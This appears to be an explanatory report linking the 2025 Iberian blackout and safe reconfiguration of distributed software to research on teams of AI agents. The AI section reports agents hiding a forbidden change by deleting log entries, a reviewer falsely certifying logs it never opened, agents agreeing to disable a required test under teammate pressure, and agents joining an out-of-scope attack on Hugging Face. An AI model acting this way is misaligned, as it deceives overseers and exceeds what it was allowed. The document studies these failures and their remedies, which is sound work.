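| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnected. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected and the grid collapsed. |

More than 2.5 gigawatts of generation disappeared in about 78 seconds. Over 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

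Each disconnection removed some of the equipment that was holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose and other plants came closer to their own thresholds. Suppose five plants each keep the voltage 2 kV lower than it would otherwise be, and their relays disconnect them at 433, 435, 437, 439 and 440 kV. If the voltage reaches 433, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 435, which disconnects the second, and so on. The fifth plant's setting is fine, but it disconnects too, because losing the other four raises the voltage to 441. If every relay were set to 440, a voltage of 433 would disconnect none of them.

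### Did the plants follow the rules?

At least ten of the disconnections broke the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), and some plants had set their relays to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Power Magazine adds that some relays had no time delay, so even a momentary spike could trigger them.

The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, as Modern Power Systems reported from the panel's earlier factual report. That is within the 380 to 420 kV range that the rest of continental Europe normally uses. The relay was on the transformer's 220 kV side, and the voltage there triggered it.

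The causes of many of the other disconnections are unknown. The panel's explanation, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), is that the plants' owners said they had no recordings of the faults. The panel also had trouble ordering events because the clocks on different instruments did not agree closely enough.

So some members of the group that failed had broken a rule. The plants that disconnected early protected their own equipment, perhaps too well, but violated their duty to stay connected, which exists for the benefit of everyone else on the grid. A power plant has to meet both requirements, and a relay setting that is very cautious about protecting equipment can disconnect the plant when it is required to stay connected.

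Full compliance might not have been enough, though. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV at times, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left at most 5 kV between the highest voltage operators could accept and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. With the usual European limit of 420 kV, the gap would have been 15 to 20 kV.

The grid had other weaknesses. Several large conventional plants absorbed or supplied the required amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and faced no penalty. Operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel concluded that several factors had combined and that there was no single root cause.

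Its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Extra inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites this finding against commentators who had blamed a lack of inertia or too much renewable energy. The way renewable plants controlled their reactive power did contribute to the blackout, but engineers can change the settings and rules for that control without removing the plants.

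The panel did not assign legal responsibility. Spain's energy regulator has since opened proceedings against several companies. MLex's *Spain's energy regulator opens new probes into power firms over 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that the regulator found signs of rule-breaking that went on well beyond the day of the blackout. These are allegations, and the companies may yet clear themselves.

### Ride-through: staying connected during a disturbance

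Power grids have long had rules to stop plants from protecting themselves in ways that harm the rest of the grid. A ride-through rule requires a plant to stay connected during a disturbance of a given size and length, even if that puts more stress on the plant than its owner might like, because disconnecting would make things worse for the other plants.

Engineers can set such a rule without asking a plant to destroy itself, because damage depends on time as well as voltage. Insulation and electronics can often survive a short surge that would ruin them if it lasted. For any voltage V, let R(V) be how long the rule requires a plant to stay connected, and let D(V) be how long its equipment can last before it suffers damage. The relay should disconnect the plant after a time T(V) such that

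R(V) ≤ T(V) < D(V).

Suppose an inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, can withstand 120% of its normal voltage for half a second. If the rule requires it to stay connected for a tenth of a second, the owner could set the relay to disconnect it after two tenths, which uses only part of the inverter's safety margin. A relay that acted immediately would protect the inverter slightly better but break the rule. If the rule required a full second, no setting could satisfy it without damaging the inverter, so either the owner would have to buy better equipment or the grid operator would have to relax the rule.

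The panel made recommendations about both plants and operators because R and D differ. It wanted grid operators to check that relay settings match the rules, and small solar installations to be able to ride through high voltage, since many rooftop systems seem to have disconnected as the voltage rose. It also wanted Spain to keep its grid within the standard European voltage range, so that plants would face these stresses less often.

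Grid operators can impose ride-through because plants have to accept the rules to connect. The plants have many owners, but on this point they have less freedom than the members of a collaborative system such as the Internet. Even so, Spain's experience suggests that a binding rule does little good unless somebody checks the plants' settings.

Large consumers can cause the same kind of trouble. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup supplies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which develops reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated the incident. The backup systems protected the computers, but the grid suddenly had far more generation than it needed, and its voltage and frequency rose until operators brought them back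 down. A ride-through rule would require data centres to tolerate short dips before switching over, just as power plants must tolerate them.

### Load shedding: cutting off some customers to save the rest

Ride-through keeps members connected, whereas load shedding deliberately disconnects some customers so that the rest keep their power. When customers use more power than the plants supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, plants disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage. To prevent this, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers as the frequency drops, until supply and demand match again.

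Suppose an area uses 1,000 megawatts and its plants can supply only 900. Cutting off a tenth of the demand keeps the rest supplied. The disconnected customers are worse off even when everything works perfectly, whereas a plant that stays connected through a disturbance may suffer no damage.

Load shedding can work well. On 24 July 2021, the Iberian Peninsula lost its connection to the rest of Europe for about an hour. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from the EU's agency for energy regulators, records that some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage.

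In April 2025, the same kind of defence failed. According to Power Magazine, the relays in both countries worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for power shortages, and this collapse began with high voltage. Cutting off customers does not fix high voltage and can make it worse, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that was absorbing reactive power. Relays can also disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the homes, which removes generation the grid needs.

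A shortage can also be too large for load shedding to handle. On 4 July 2025, a wire broke on a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic, some generation was then lost, and the remaining lines became overloaded. Part of the grid was cut off from the rest, with far too little generation of its own. Load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed at once (ENTSO-E, *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic*, 2026). If the plants in the earlier example could supply only 400 megawatts and the relays could cut demand by no more than half, the area would still be 100 megawatts short, and cutting off some customers would not keep the power on for the rest.

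The panel on the Iberian blackout recommended that load-shedding schemes take account of local solar generation and that defence plans respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency. Lawmakers are also beginning to decide which large customers should be disconnected in an emergency. A Texas law of 2025 requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more, which include many data centres, to have equipment that lets grid operators disconnect them then.

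## Do teams of AI agents show the same gap?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Because developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and raise concerns, an agent might notice that its action would harm the larger system, whereas a relay cannot detect that disconnecting its power plant will harm the rest of the grid. A team of well-behaved agents might therefore catch group failures that simpler machines miss.

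Experiments in 2026 often found the opposite. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. When both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause.

### One agent against nine

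In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

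No software could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost within the $1,000 budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget pays for treating only 14, so software that stays within it misses at least half the cases. The experiment measured how much of one goal the agents gave up for the other.

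Srinivasan and colleagues tested two arrangements, running each about 30 times with each of five Claude models. In one, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a project manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coder agents. All nine agents used the same model and shared their files, but the coders could not message each other.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught a smaller share of septic patients than the single agents' software did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

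A second task did not show the same pattern of better models making worse teams. The agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would get many views, with at most 5% misinformation. Most of the popular articles in the collection were false. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from tests of its model alone, or even from the same team's results on another task.

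Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as their standard, so a small gap means the team made much the same compromise as one agent would have. The software could still be unsafe for a hospital to use.

### Why the teams missed more patients

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, whether any had seen that it missed patients, and how those that saw this responded. Some tried to fix the problem. Others said that fixing it was a colleague's job, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested less than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found it.

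Keeping to an assigned module is usually sensible, since an agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it disagreed could cause other dangers. But if all eight coders keep to their modules, perhaps nobody will check how many patients the finished software misses. People are less likely to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Across all five models, the single agents' software caught 24 percentage points more of the septic patients than the teams' software did. Adjusting statistically for testing, finding harm and attempting a fix reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could have been chance. Even the 84% doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed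 which agents ran tests.

### What brought the teams back

Most of the obvious remedies failed. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

Two other changes did better. One was a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The other was a safety document that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work and gave to every coder. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the plain team's safety score in Srinivasan and colleagues' results, averaged over the five models.

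| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The figures for group chat on the sepsis task and for the safety lead on the news task could be due to chance. Only combining the lead and the document worked fairly consistently, and that closed just part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead did more testing and fixing. The document barely changed the amount of testing, but it probably made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

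However, an agent given responsibility for checking its teammates' work may not check all of it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), one agent reviewed its teammates' test logs after a teammate had deleted entries from its own log to hide a forbidden change. The reviewer gave a false all-clear if it opened only some of the logs, failed to report the deletion, and still made a claim about every log. Two newer Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, never did this with one or four teammates, but did it in 74% of runs with sixteen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time. Further tests linked the failures to the amount of work under review, so a safety lead in a large team may need a way to prove what it has checked.

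### When each agent works for a different person

Agents in a software team share a task, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, developers sharing a queue for adding code before a release, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and people sharing a food order or travel booking. Either one agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent, which in some cases could send messages.

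Even when they could exchange messages, the separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. Using Claude Opus 5, they achieved 30% of the best possible result in the computing budget setting, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the code queue setting, they achieved 81%, compared with 92%. These are mostly failures to reach a group goal G, and an unfinished research job doesn't hurt anyone.

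The clinic task bears more directly on safety. The clinic's calendar is full, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving somebody's routine appointment to another time. Opus 5 teams did this by the deadline for about 71% of urgent patients, and the coordinator did it for 84%. In most of the teams' failures, an agent had booked the urgent patient for a later day without moving any routine appointment. Missing information usually wasn't the cause. Even when the facts about a patient arrived in several separate calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the failures.

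The agents were protecting routine patients from a small inconvenience, to the detriment of someone in more danger. Three added instructions, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, raised the teams' success rate to 95%, higher than the coordinator's.

No single remedy worked everywhere. In the computing setting, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead improved the Claude teams' results there. But when groups ordered food or booked travel, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. Agents often checked out before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of the attempts they reran unchanged.

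### How a requirement gets lost when designers divide it up

An earlier formal account describes what these failures have in common. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, start with a global specification F\*, which describes how the designer wants the whole system to behave. Agents usually can't work from F\* directly, because each sees only part of the situation. The designer therefore writes a local specification for each agent, F̂₁ to F̂ₙ, and treats them together as a substitute for F\*:

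F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ

where ∧ means "and". Harmful emergent behaviour is behaviour that satisfies F̂ but violates F\*. The local specifications resemble the member requirements S1 to Sn, and F\* can include both the group requirement SG and the group goal G.

The account also identifies two sources of error. Dividing F\* into local specifications may leave something out, and an agent's planning or learning may only roughly satisfy its local specification. Perfecting every agent would remove only the second error.

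Altmann and colleagues demonstrate this in a small simulated world with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. An agent starts in each room and has to reach a flag in the other. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the flag, so it takes the shortest route. Each route would be ideal if the other agent weren't there. But the agents start at equal distances from the doorway, so they arrive together and block each other, which is the kind of deadlock Sifakis warned about. The run ends after 30 steps with neither agent at its flag.

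One repair varies the penalty for each step according to where the agent is. The route with the lowest total penalty through the right-hand room then curves around the middle, so the agent there reaches the doorway after the other has gone through. Both agents reach their flags in about 17 steps on average, though neither plan takes the other agent into account. Another repair, for agents that learn by trial and error, adds an extra target that sends one agent on a short detour. Those runs took 13 steps, but the training worked in only six of ten attempts.

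A designer has to know about the jam before making either repair, and a real building has more than two agents and one doorway. But the sepsis result fits the account. Catching nearly every case was a property of the finished software, and a coder could complete its module without achieving it. The safety document put that part of F\* into every coder's instructions, and the safety lead's job was to check F\* as a whole.

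Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, offer a broader classification, which sorts risks by how many language models interact:

| Level | Scale | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Two to five agents | One model obeys an instruction hidden in another's output; private information leaks between agents. |
| Meso | Dozens to hundreds | Similar models agree too early on a wrong answer; one agent's error spreads as others reuse its work. |
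| Macro | The whole system | Each agent does well by its own measure while the group suffers; agents collude or split into opposing camps. |

They call the classification "conceptual and preliminary" and leave experiments to later work. Its boundaries are already doubtful, since Paliskara and colleagues found something like the first macro risk in the code queue with only four agents. Their warning that a supervising agent may share the biases of the agents it monitors is more useful. It applies to the safety leads in the sepsis experiment, which used the same model as their colleagues.

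### Failing to object, and objecting in vain

A team may produce something unsafe because nobody takes responsibility for safety, or because one member objects and the others carry on to finish the task. *Aligning AI Teams* measured the first kind of failure. It recorded whether agents tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, but not how often a team overrode an objection.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) similarly distinguishes two ways a team can agree on a wrong answer. Either the agents who disagree stay silent, or they speak up and fail to change the others' answers. Getting more agents to speak up helps only if the others will reconsider.

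The best evidence of overridden objections comes from the transcripts that Shen and colleagues read. In simulated consulting firms, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. The other agents ignored them and then left them off later emails. The researchers did not report how often this happened. The overall gap between teams and single agents also did not appear in every model. It was absent in the two GPT models tested, one of which already scored low on ethics when working alone. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but not on the news task.

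*Worse Together* counted a different kind of override, in which an agent made a change that went against another user's request. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of team runs in the food and travel scenarios, depending on the model. Only nine of those 25 scenarios involved safety. For example, one person had to eat early because of medication. The researchers did not show that the overrides caused the poor results.

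Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps objecting under pressure from its teammates. When a single teammate pressed for something unsafe, the leading models passed at least 93% of tests. In a separate software task, a teammate asked the agent to approve switching off a required test. Opus 5.5 agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it agreed in only 8%, so support for the request mattered more than the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never agreed. The study used scripted teammates and measured how often an agent drops its objection, not how often a team overrules an agent that maintains one.

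Something similar happened outside these experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which attributed the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

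The consulting tasks in *Aligning AI Teams* came closest to testing a remedy for overridden objections. Some teams had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with authority over everyone else. With Opus 4.1, these teams wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent. But the scores covered only the final proposals, so it is unclear whether the lead had to overrule anybody.

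## How is safety defined for a distributed application that changes while it runs?

The groups described so far mostly kept the same software and connections, but real groups often have to change these without stopping. A platoon might install new braking software while driving at 90 km/h, and a hospital might change the encryption on its patient monitors while nurses are relying on them. A change to a system's parts, connections or behaviour while it keeps running is called a transformation. A system that is safe before and after a transformation can still pass through a dangerous state during it.

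A distributed application is a program whose parts run on several machines and communicate over a network. Halasz and Buhnova adopted a definition of safety which requires that such an application "and its parts" can "continue operating in a safe manner" both during a transformation and after it. They credit this definition to *Composing adaptive software* (McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2004), a survey of ways to replace parts of a program with ones better suited to its current surroundings.

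Suppose three lorries in a platoon are changing to a new format for their braking warnings. If the first and last lorries change before the middle one, the middle one cannot read the leader's warnings. The definition requires safety "during" the change, so it rules out this order unless the lorries widen their gaps first. It also requires safety "after" the change, so the new format has to work once all three lorries are using it. Because the middle lorry is one of the application's "parts", the definition seems to forbid leaving it without warnings for the sake of the other two.

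In the symbols used earlier, if a transformation starts at time t₀, the strict reading is that

SG ∧ S1 ∧ S2 ∧ … ∧ Sn

must hold at every moment from t₀ onwards. The definition doesn't supply these requirements. It explains safety as operating "in a safe manner", which is circular, so engineers have to decide for themselves what counts as safe for the group and for each member. Halasz and Buhnova pair it with a second definition, the "avoidance of hazards to the physical environment", which at least specifies what kind of danger to look for.

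### Does the definition allow exceptions?

Taken literally, "continue operating" would forbid a member even to pause, although most methods for changing software safely pause parts of it. In *Concurrency and Complexity in Verifying Dynamic Adaptation*, Biyani and Kulkarni (2005) argue that during a change a system needs to satisfy only its safety properties, which rule out bad events, and not its liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. On this view, a paused member may stop making progress as long as it does nothing dangerous, and the system only has to finish the change.

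A more permissive approach suspends the requirements while the system adapts. *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (2014), which includes a case study on autonomous transport vehicles, models a system whose current constraints stop applying when it begins to adapt. The system then looks for a new state whose constraints it can meet. For a moving vehicle, engineers would also need a condition that holds throughout the search, such as a minimum distance from people.

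Another approach allows exceptions only in unusual circumstances. *Cautious adaptation of defiant components* deals with components that engineers cannot adapt to meet both their own requirements and those of the larger system. It proposes wrapping such a component in software that changes its behaviour only in exceptional conditions. The researchers tested this on drones and boats that deliver organs for transplant.

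The wording that Halasz and Buhnova quote includes none of these exceptions. An engineer who wants one has to state which requirement may lapse, for how long, and what must remain true in the meantime. For example, the middle lorry might be allowed to miss warnings for up to five seconds, provided that it stays at least 78 metres behind the leader throughout. It needs that gap when it relies on its own sensors, so its crew would be in no more danger than before.

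### Waiting until a part is idle

The standard answer to when to change a part predates the 2004 definition and comes from *The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990), which adapts a well-known puzzle about philosophers at a round table. Each philosopher needs two forks to eat and shares them with the neighbours on either side. If every philosopher is waiting for a neighbour's fork, nobody eats. The philosophers represent software components, and replacing one at the wrong moment can leave all of them waiting.

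Kramer and Magee propose changing a component only when it is quiescent, which means that it is not in the middle of an exchange and no other component can start an exchange that needs it. To reach this state, the system first pauses every component that might start such an exchange. Applying the rule requires knowing how the components are connected, but not what each one is calculating.

That makes quiescence widely applicable but disruptive. *Ensuring the Consistency of Adaptation through Inter- and Intra-Component Dependency Analysis* (Sadeghi, Esfahani and Malek, 2017) gives the example of software that helps emergency services decide where to send people. Its map component estimates travel times by dividing by speed, so it fails when the speed is zero. To install a corrected component under Kramer and Magee's rule, the system would have to pause five others, including the user interface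 at headquarters, because each might call the map component.

Later methods pause less by using more information. Tranquility allows the replacement unless the map has already taken part in an unfinished task and may be needed for it again. Version consistency, which Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues describe in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, gives each task an identifier and makes sure that the same map, old or new, handles all of that task's requests.

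Sadeghi and colleagues' method, Savasana, analyses the components' source code. In one task, it showed that the system could replace the map between two uses, because the later steps would reset the stored latitude, longitude and travel time before reading them. Tranquility would have made the system wait until the task had finished using the map. But rival companies in an ecosystem may be unwilling to share the source code that Savasana needs.

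### Changing the encryption on a live video stream

When parts on several machines have to change together, engineers also need to choose the order of the changes. Zhang, Yang, McKinley and Cheng proposed a method for choosing that order in *Adding Safeness to Dynamic Adaptation Techniques* (2004). McKinley and Cheng had also co-written the survey that Halasz and Buhnova cite.

Their method counts a change as safe if it meets two conditions. It must not interrupt an atomic communication, which is an exchange that could cause errors if cut short. It must also preserve every dependency between parts, such as an encoder's need for a matching decoder.

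They demonstrated the method on a server that sends encrypted video to a laptop and a handheld computer. The operators want to strengthen the encryption from 64-bit to 128-bit without interrupting the video. Seven parts are available:

| Machine | Parts |
|---|---|
| Server | E1, a 64-bit encoder; E2, a 128-bit encoder |
| Handheld | D1, a 64-bit decoder; D2, a dual decoder that handles both; D3, a 128-bit decoder |
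| Laptop | D4, a 64-bit decoder; D5, a 128-bit decoder |

The system starts with E1, D1 and D4, and should end with E2, D3 and D5. Zhang (2007), in *A Formal Approach to Providing Assurance to Dynamically Adaptive Software*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the constraints as formulas. The server must have exactly one encoder, so that it never sends unencrypted video. The handheld must have exactly one decoder, because it lacks the computing power for two. The encoders also need the right decoders:

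E1 ⇒ (D1 ∨ D2) ∧ D4

E2 ⇒ (D2 ∨ D3) ∧ D5

Here ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "requires", so the first formula means that the 64-bit encoder requires D1 or D2 on the handheld, and D4 on the laptop.

(The dissertation's text describes the one-decoder limit as applying to every device, but its formula covers only the handheld. The solution depends on the laptop being able to hold two decoders. If a laptop decoder receives a packet in the other format, it passes the packet on to the next decoder.)

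### Why the obvious orders fail

An operator might remove all the 64-bit parts and then install the 128-bit ones. Between those two steps the server would have no encoder, and anyone intercepting the stream could watch the video.

Installing the 128-bit encoder first would keep the video secret, but neither the laptop nor the handheld could decode it. Installing the 128-bit decoders first works on the laptop, which can hold both kinds of decoder. On the handheld, D3 would have to replace D1, and the handheld could no longer decode the 64-bit packets the server was still sending.

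Even changing everything at the same instant would fail, because packets the server had already encrypted with E1 would still be crossing the network. When they arrived, neither machine would still have a decoder for them. Replacing the encoder halfway through a packet could also produce a packet that no decoder can read.

### A path through safe configurations

A configuration is a set of installed parts. Seven parts give 2⁷ = 128 possible configurations, of which only eight satisfy all the constraints. Zhang and colleagues represent each of these safe configurations as a point on a graph and draw an arrow from one to another if a single available change turns the first into the second. Each arrow has a weight, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route from the starting configuration to the final one with the lowest total weight.

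Zhang used the delay to packets, in milliseconds, as the cost. The cheapest route has five steps:

| Step | Change | Server | Handheld | Laptop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | E1 | D1 | D4 | |
| 1 | Give the handheld the dual decoder | E1 | D2 | D4 | 10 |
| 2 | Add the laptop's 128-bit decoder | E1 | D2 | D4, D5 | 10 |
| 3 | Switch to the 128-bit encoder | E2 | D2 | D4, D5 | 10 |
| 4 | Remove the laptop's 64-bit decoder | E2 | D2 | D5 | 10 |
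| 5 | Give the handheld the 128-bit decoder | E2 | D3 | D5 | 10 |

In every row, the server has one encoder and the handheld has one decoder. Until step 3, the server uses E1, the handheld has D1 or D2, and the laptop has D4, as the first formula requires. From step 3 onwards, the server uses E2, the handheld has D2 or D3, and the laptop has D5, as the second formula requires. The route is therefore safe with respect to the dependencies, and it takes 50 milliseconds in total.

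The route needs the dual decoder because of step 3, in which the server switches encoders while nothing else changes. The decoders must work immediately before and after that switch. The laptop can do this by holding D4 and D5 together, but the handheld needs D2. Steps 1 and 2 prepare for the switch, and steps 4 and 5 remove what is no longer needed. Swapping the first two steps, or the last two, would be equally safe and have the same total cost.

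Timing within each step also matters. The handheld must finish decoding its current packet before D2 replaces D1, and the server must finish encrypting its current packet before E2 replaces E1. Some 64-bit packets may still be in transit after step 3, so the laptop must keep D4 and the handheld must keep D2 until the last of them arrives.

Zhang's list of possible changes also includes replacing the encoder and both 64-bit decoders in a single coordinated step. That would be safe if the server stopped sending and waited for the machines to decode the last 64-bit packet, but it would cause a delay of 150 milliseconds. The five small steps cause a third as much delay in total because they keep most of the system running.

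### What the handheld could lose

The example also shows how much depends on the words "its parts". If the operators cared only that nobody sent unencrypted video and that the laptop kept its picture, they could skip the dual decoder. They would add D5 to the laptop, switch the server to E2, replace the handheld's D1 with D3, and remove D4 from the laptop. By Zhang's figures, these four steps would total 40 milliseconds, 10 fewer than the path that uses the dual decoder.

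Between the second and third steps, however, the handheld could not decode anything. Its own requirement would then fail, even though the group requirement would still hold. The constraints in the two formulas rule out this route because they include the handheld's decoder whichever encoder the server uses.

For most video the loss would be trivial, and an operator might reasonably allow it. It would matter more if the handheld belonged to a surgeon following an operation from another room. The graph can represent either decision. To allow the exception, an engineer would add the configuration E2, D1, D4, D5 to the safe set, and the search would then choose the lower-weight route. The algorithm cannot determine whether that configuration should be in the set.

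### Carrying out the steps

In Zhang and colleagues' design, a program called the adaptation manager chooses the route and sends instructions to a smaller program on each machine, called an agent. These agents follow fixed rules and don't use language models. For each step, the manager signals the agents involved to prepare. Each agent waits until its machine reaches a safe moment, holds it there, makes the change and reports back. When every agent has reported, the manager signals them to resume.

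A step can fail because a message is lost or because a machine is busy with an exchange too long for it to reach a safe moment in a reasonable time. If the manager has not yet told any machine to resume, it cancels the step and the agents restore the previous configuration. Otherwise it has to complete the step, because a machine that was told to resume may already be acting on the change.

After a cancelled step, the manager tries again, then looks for another route, then tries to return to the starting configuration. If these attempts fail, it leaves the system as it is and asks a person for help. Stopping there is acceptable because every configuration on the route is safe. A system stuck after step 2 would still be using the old encryption, but both machines would be receiving video.

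Zhang proves that a change meets the two conditions exactly when it follows a route through safe configurations and makes every step at a safe moment. In the proof, Zhang assumes that each step happens either completely or not at all. Otherwise, a step could pass through an unsafe configuration that the graph would not show.

### Stating the requirement in temporal logic

The graph describes which parts are present, but a safety requirement may also concern the order of events. Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). In LTL, □p means that p is always true, and ◇p means that p is true now or will be later. For example, □(sent → ◇decoded) means that whenever the server sends a packet, some machine eventually decodes it.

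A program that changes while it runs may have to satisfy one requirement before the change and a different one afterwards. Zhang and Cheng developed an extension called A-LTL to make this easier to write. It adds an "adapt" operator, ⇀. The formula

(φ ∧ ◇request) ⇀Ω ψ

describes the simplest kind of change. The program starts out satisfying φ, the old requirement, and receives a request to change. At some later point φ stops applying, and from the next state onwards the program satisfies ψ, the new requirement. The symbol Ω stands for any extra condition on the last state before the switch and the first state after it.

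In the video example, φ could be "the server uses 64-bit encryption, and a machine eventually decodes every packet the server sends". The program has to satisfy φ completely before it switches. This condition expresses in logic the need to wait for a safe moment, because the program cannot switch while a packet is still undecoded.

Some programs might never reach such a moment by themselves, because new packets keep arriving. Zhang therefore describes two other patterns. In guided adaptation, the program first restricts what it does, for example by accepting no new packets, until it finishes its old work. The manager and agents in the video example follow this pattern. In overlap adaptation, the new behaviour begins before the old behaviour ends, which suits services that cannot pause.

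Zhang proved that A-LTL cannot express anything that LTL cannot, but A-LTL formulas for changing programs are shorter and easier to check by eye.

### Requirements that may lapse and requirements that may not

A-LTL is useful for the question of exceptions because Zhang divides requirements into local properties and global invariants. Local properties apply to one version of the program and may stop applying when the program changes to another version. Global invariants apply at all times, including during the change.

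One of Zhang's examples is a component that encrypts packets before sending them. While the 64-bit version is running, every packet that goes in must come out with 64-bit encryption. This is a local property, and it must stop applying for the component to switch to 128-bit encryption. The global invariants are that the component never sends a packet unencrypted, never loses a packet, and never sends a packet it has not received.

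Zhang also proved that some global invariants need no separate check. If a bad condition can be recognised from a single state, such as "this packet is unencrypted", and neither the old version nor the new one ever allows it, then it cannot occur during a change that follows any of the three patterns. This does not extend to every requirement that spans several states. Suppose a robot's speed setting must never jump by more than 5 km/h from one moment to the next. The old program keeps it at 20 km/h and the new one at 8 km/h, so neither program breaks the rule, but switching from one to the other does. An engineer could prevent this by putting the limit into Ω, which would force the old program to slow the robot down before the switch.

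The same division can describe how far a group may sacrifice a member. Engineers can make a member requirement Si either a global invariant, which no transformation may break, or a local property, which can lapse. They can use A-LTL to enforce either choice, but not to decide between them. A-LTL describes only the order of events, so it cannot limit a lapse to, say, five seconds. Zhang's extension, TA-LTL, adds time limits.

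### Checking the system before, during and after

Cheng's research group describes its aim in *Bio Inspired Techniques to Support High Assurance Dynamically Adaptive Systems* as ensuring safe, acceptable behaviour "before, during, and after adaptation". Engineers can check the old and new versions with ordinary methods. Biyani and Kulkarni explain that the period in between is harder to check because the system then has both old and new parts. Each such mixture is in effect another program that engineers have to check.

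If n machines each make one change, in any order, there are n! possible orders and 2ⁿ − 2 possible mixtures of changed and unchanged machines. Three machines give 6 orders and 6 mixtures. Ten machines give more than 3.6 million orders and 1,022 mixtures.

Biyani and Kulkarni's remedy is to restrict the order in which the machines change. If the ten machines always change in the same sequence, there are only nine mixtures to check, but each machine has to wait its turn, so the transformation may take longer. Engineers can also compromise by allowing a few machines to change at the same time. For every mixture they allow, they need to find a condition that stays true while that mixture is running and is strong enough to rule out bad events. They also have to check each step from one mixture to the next.

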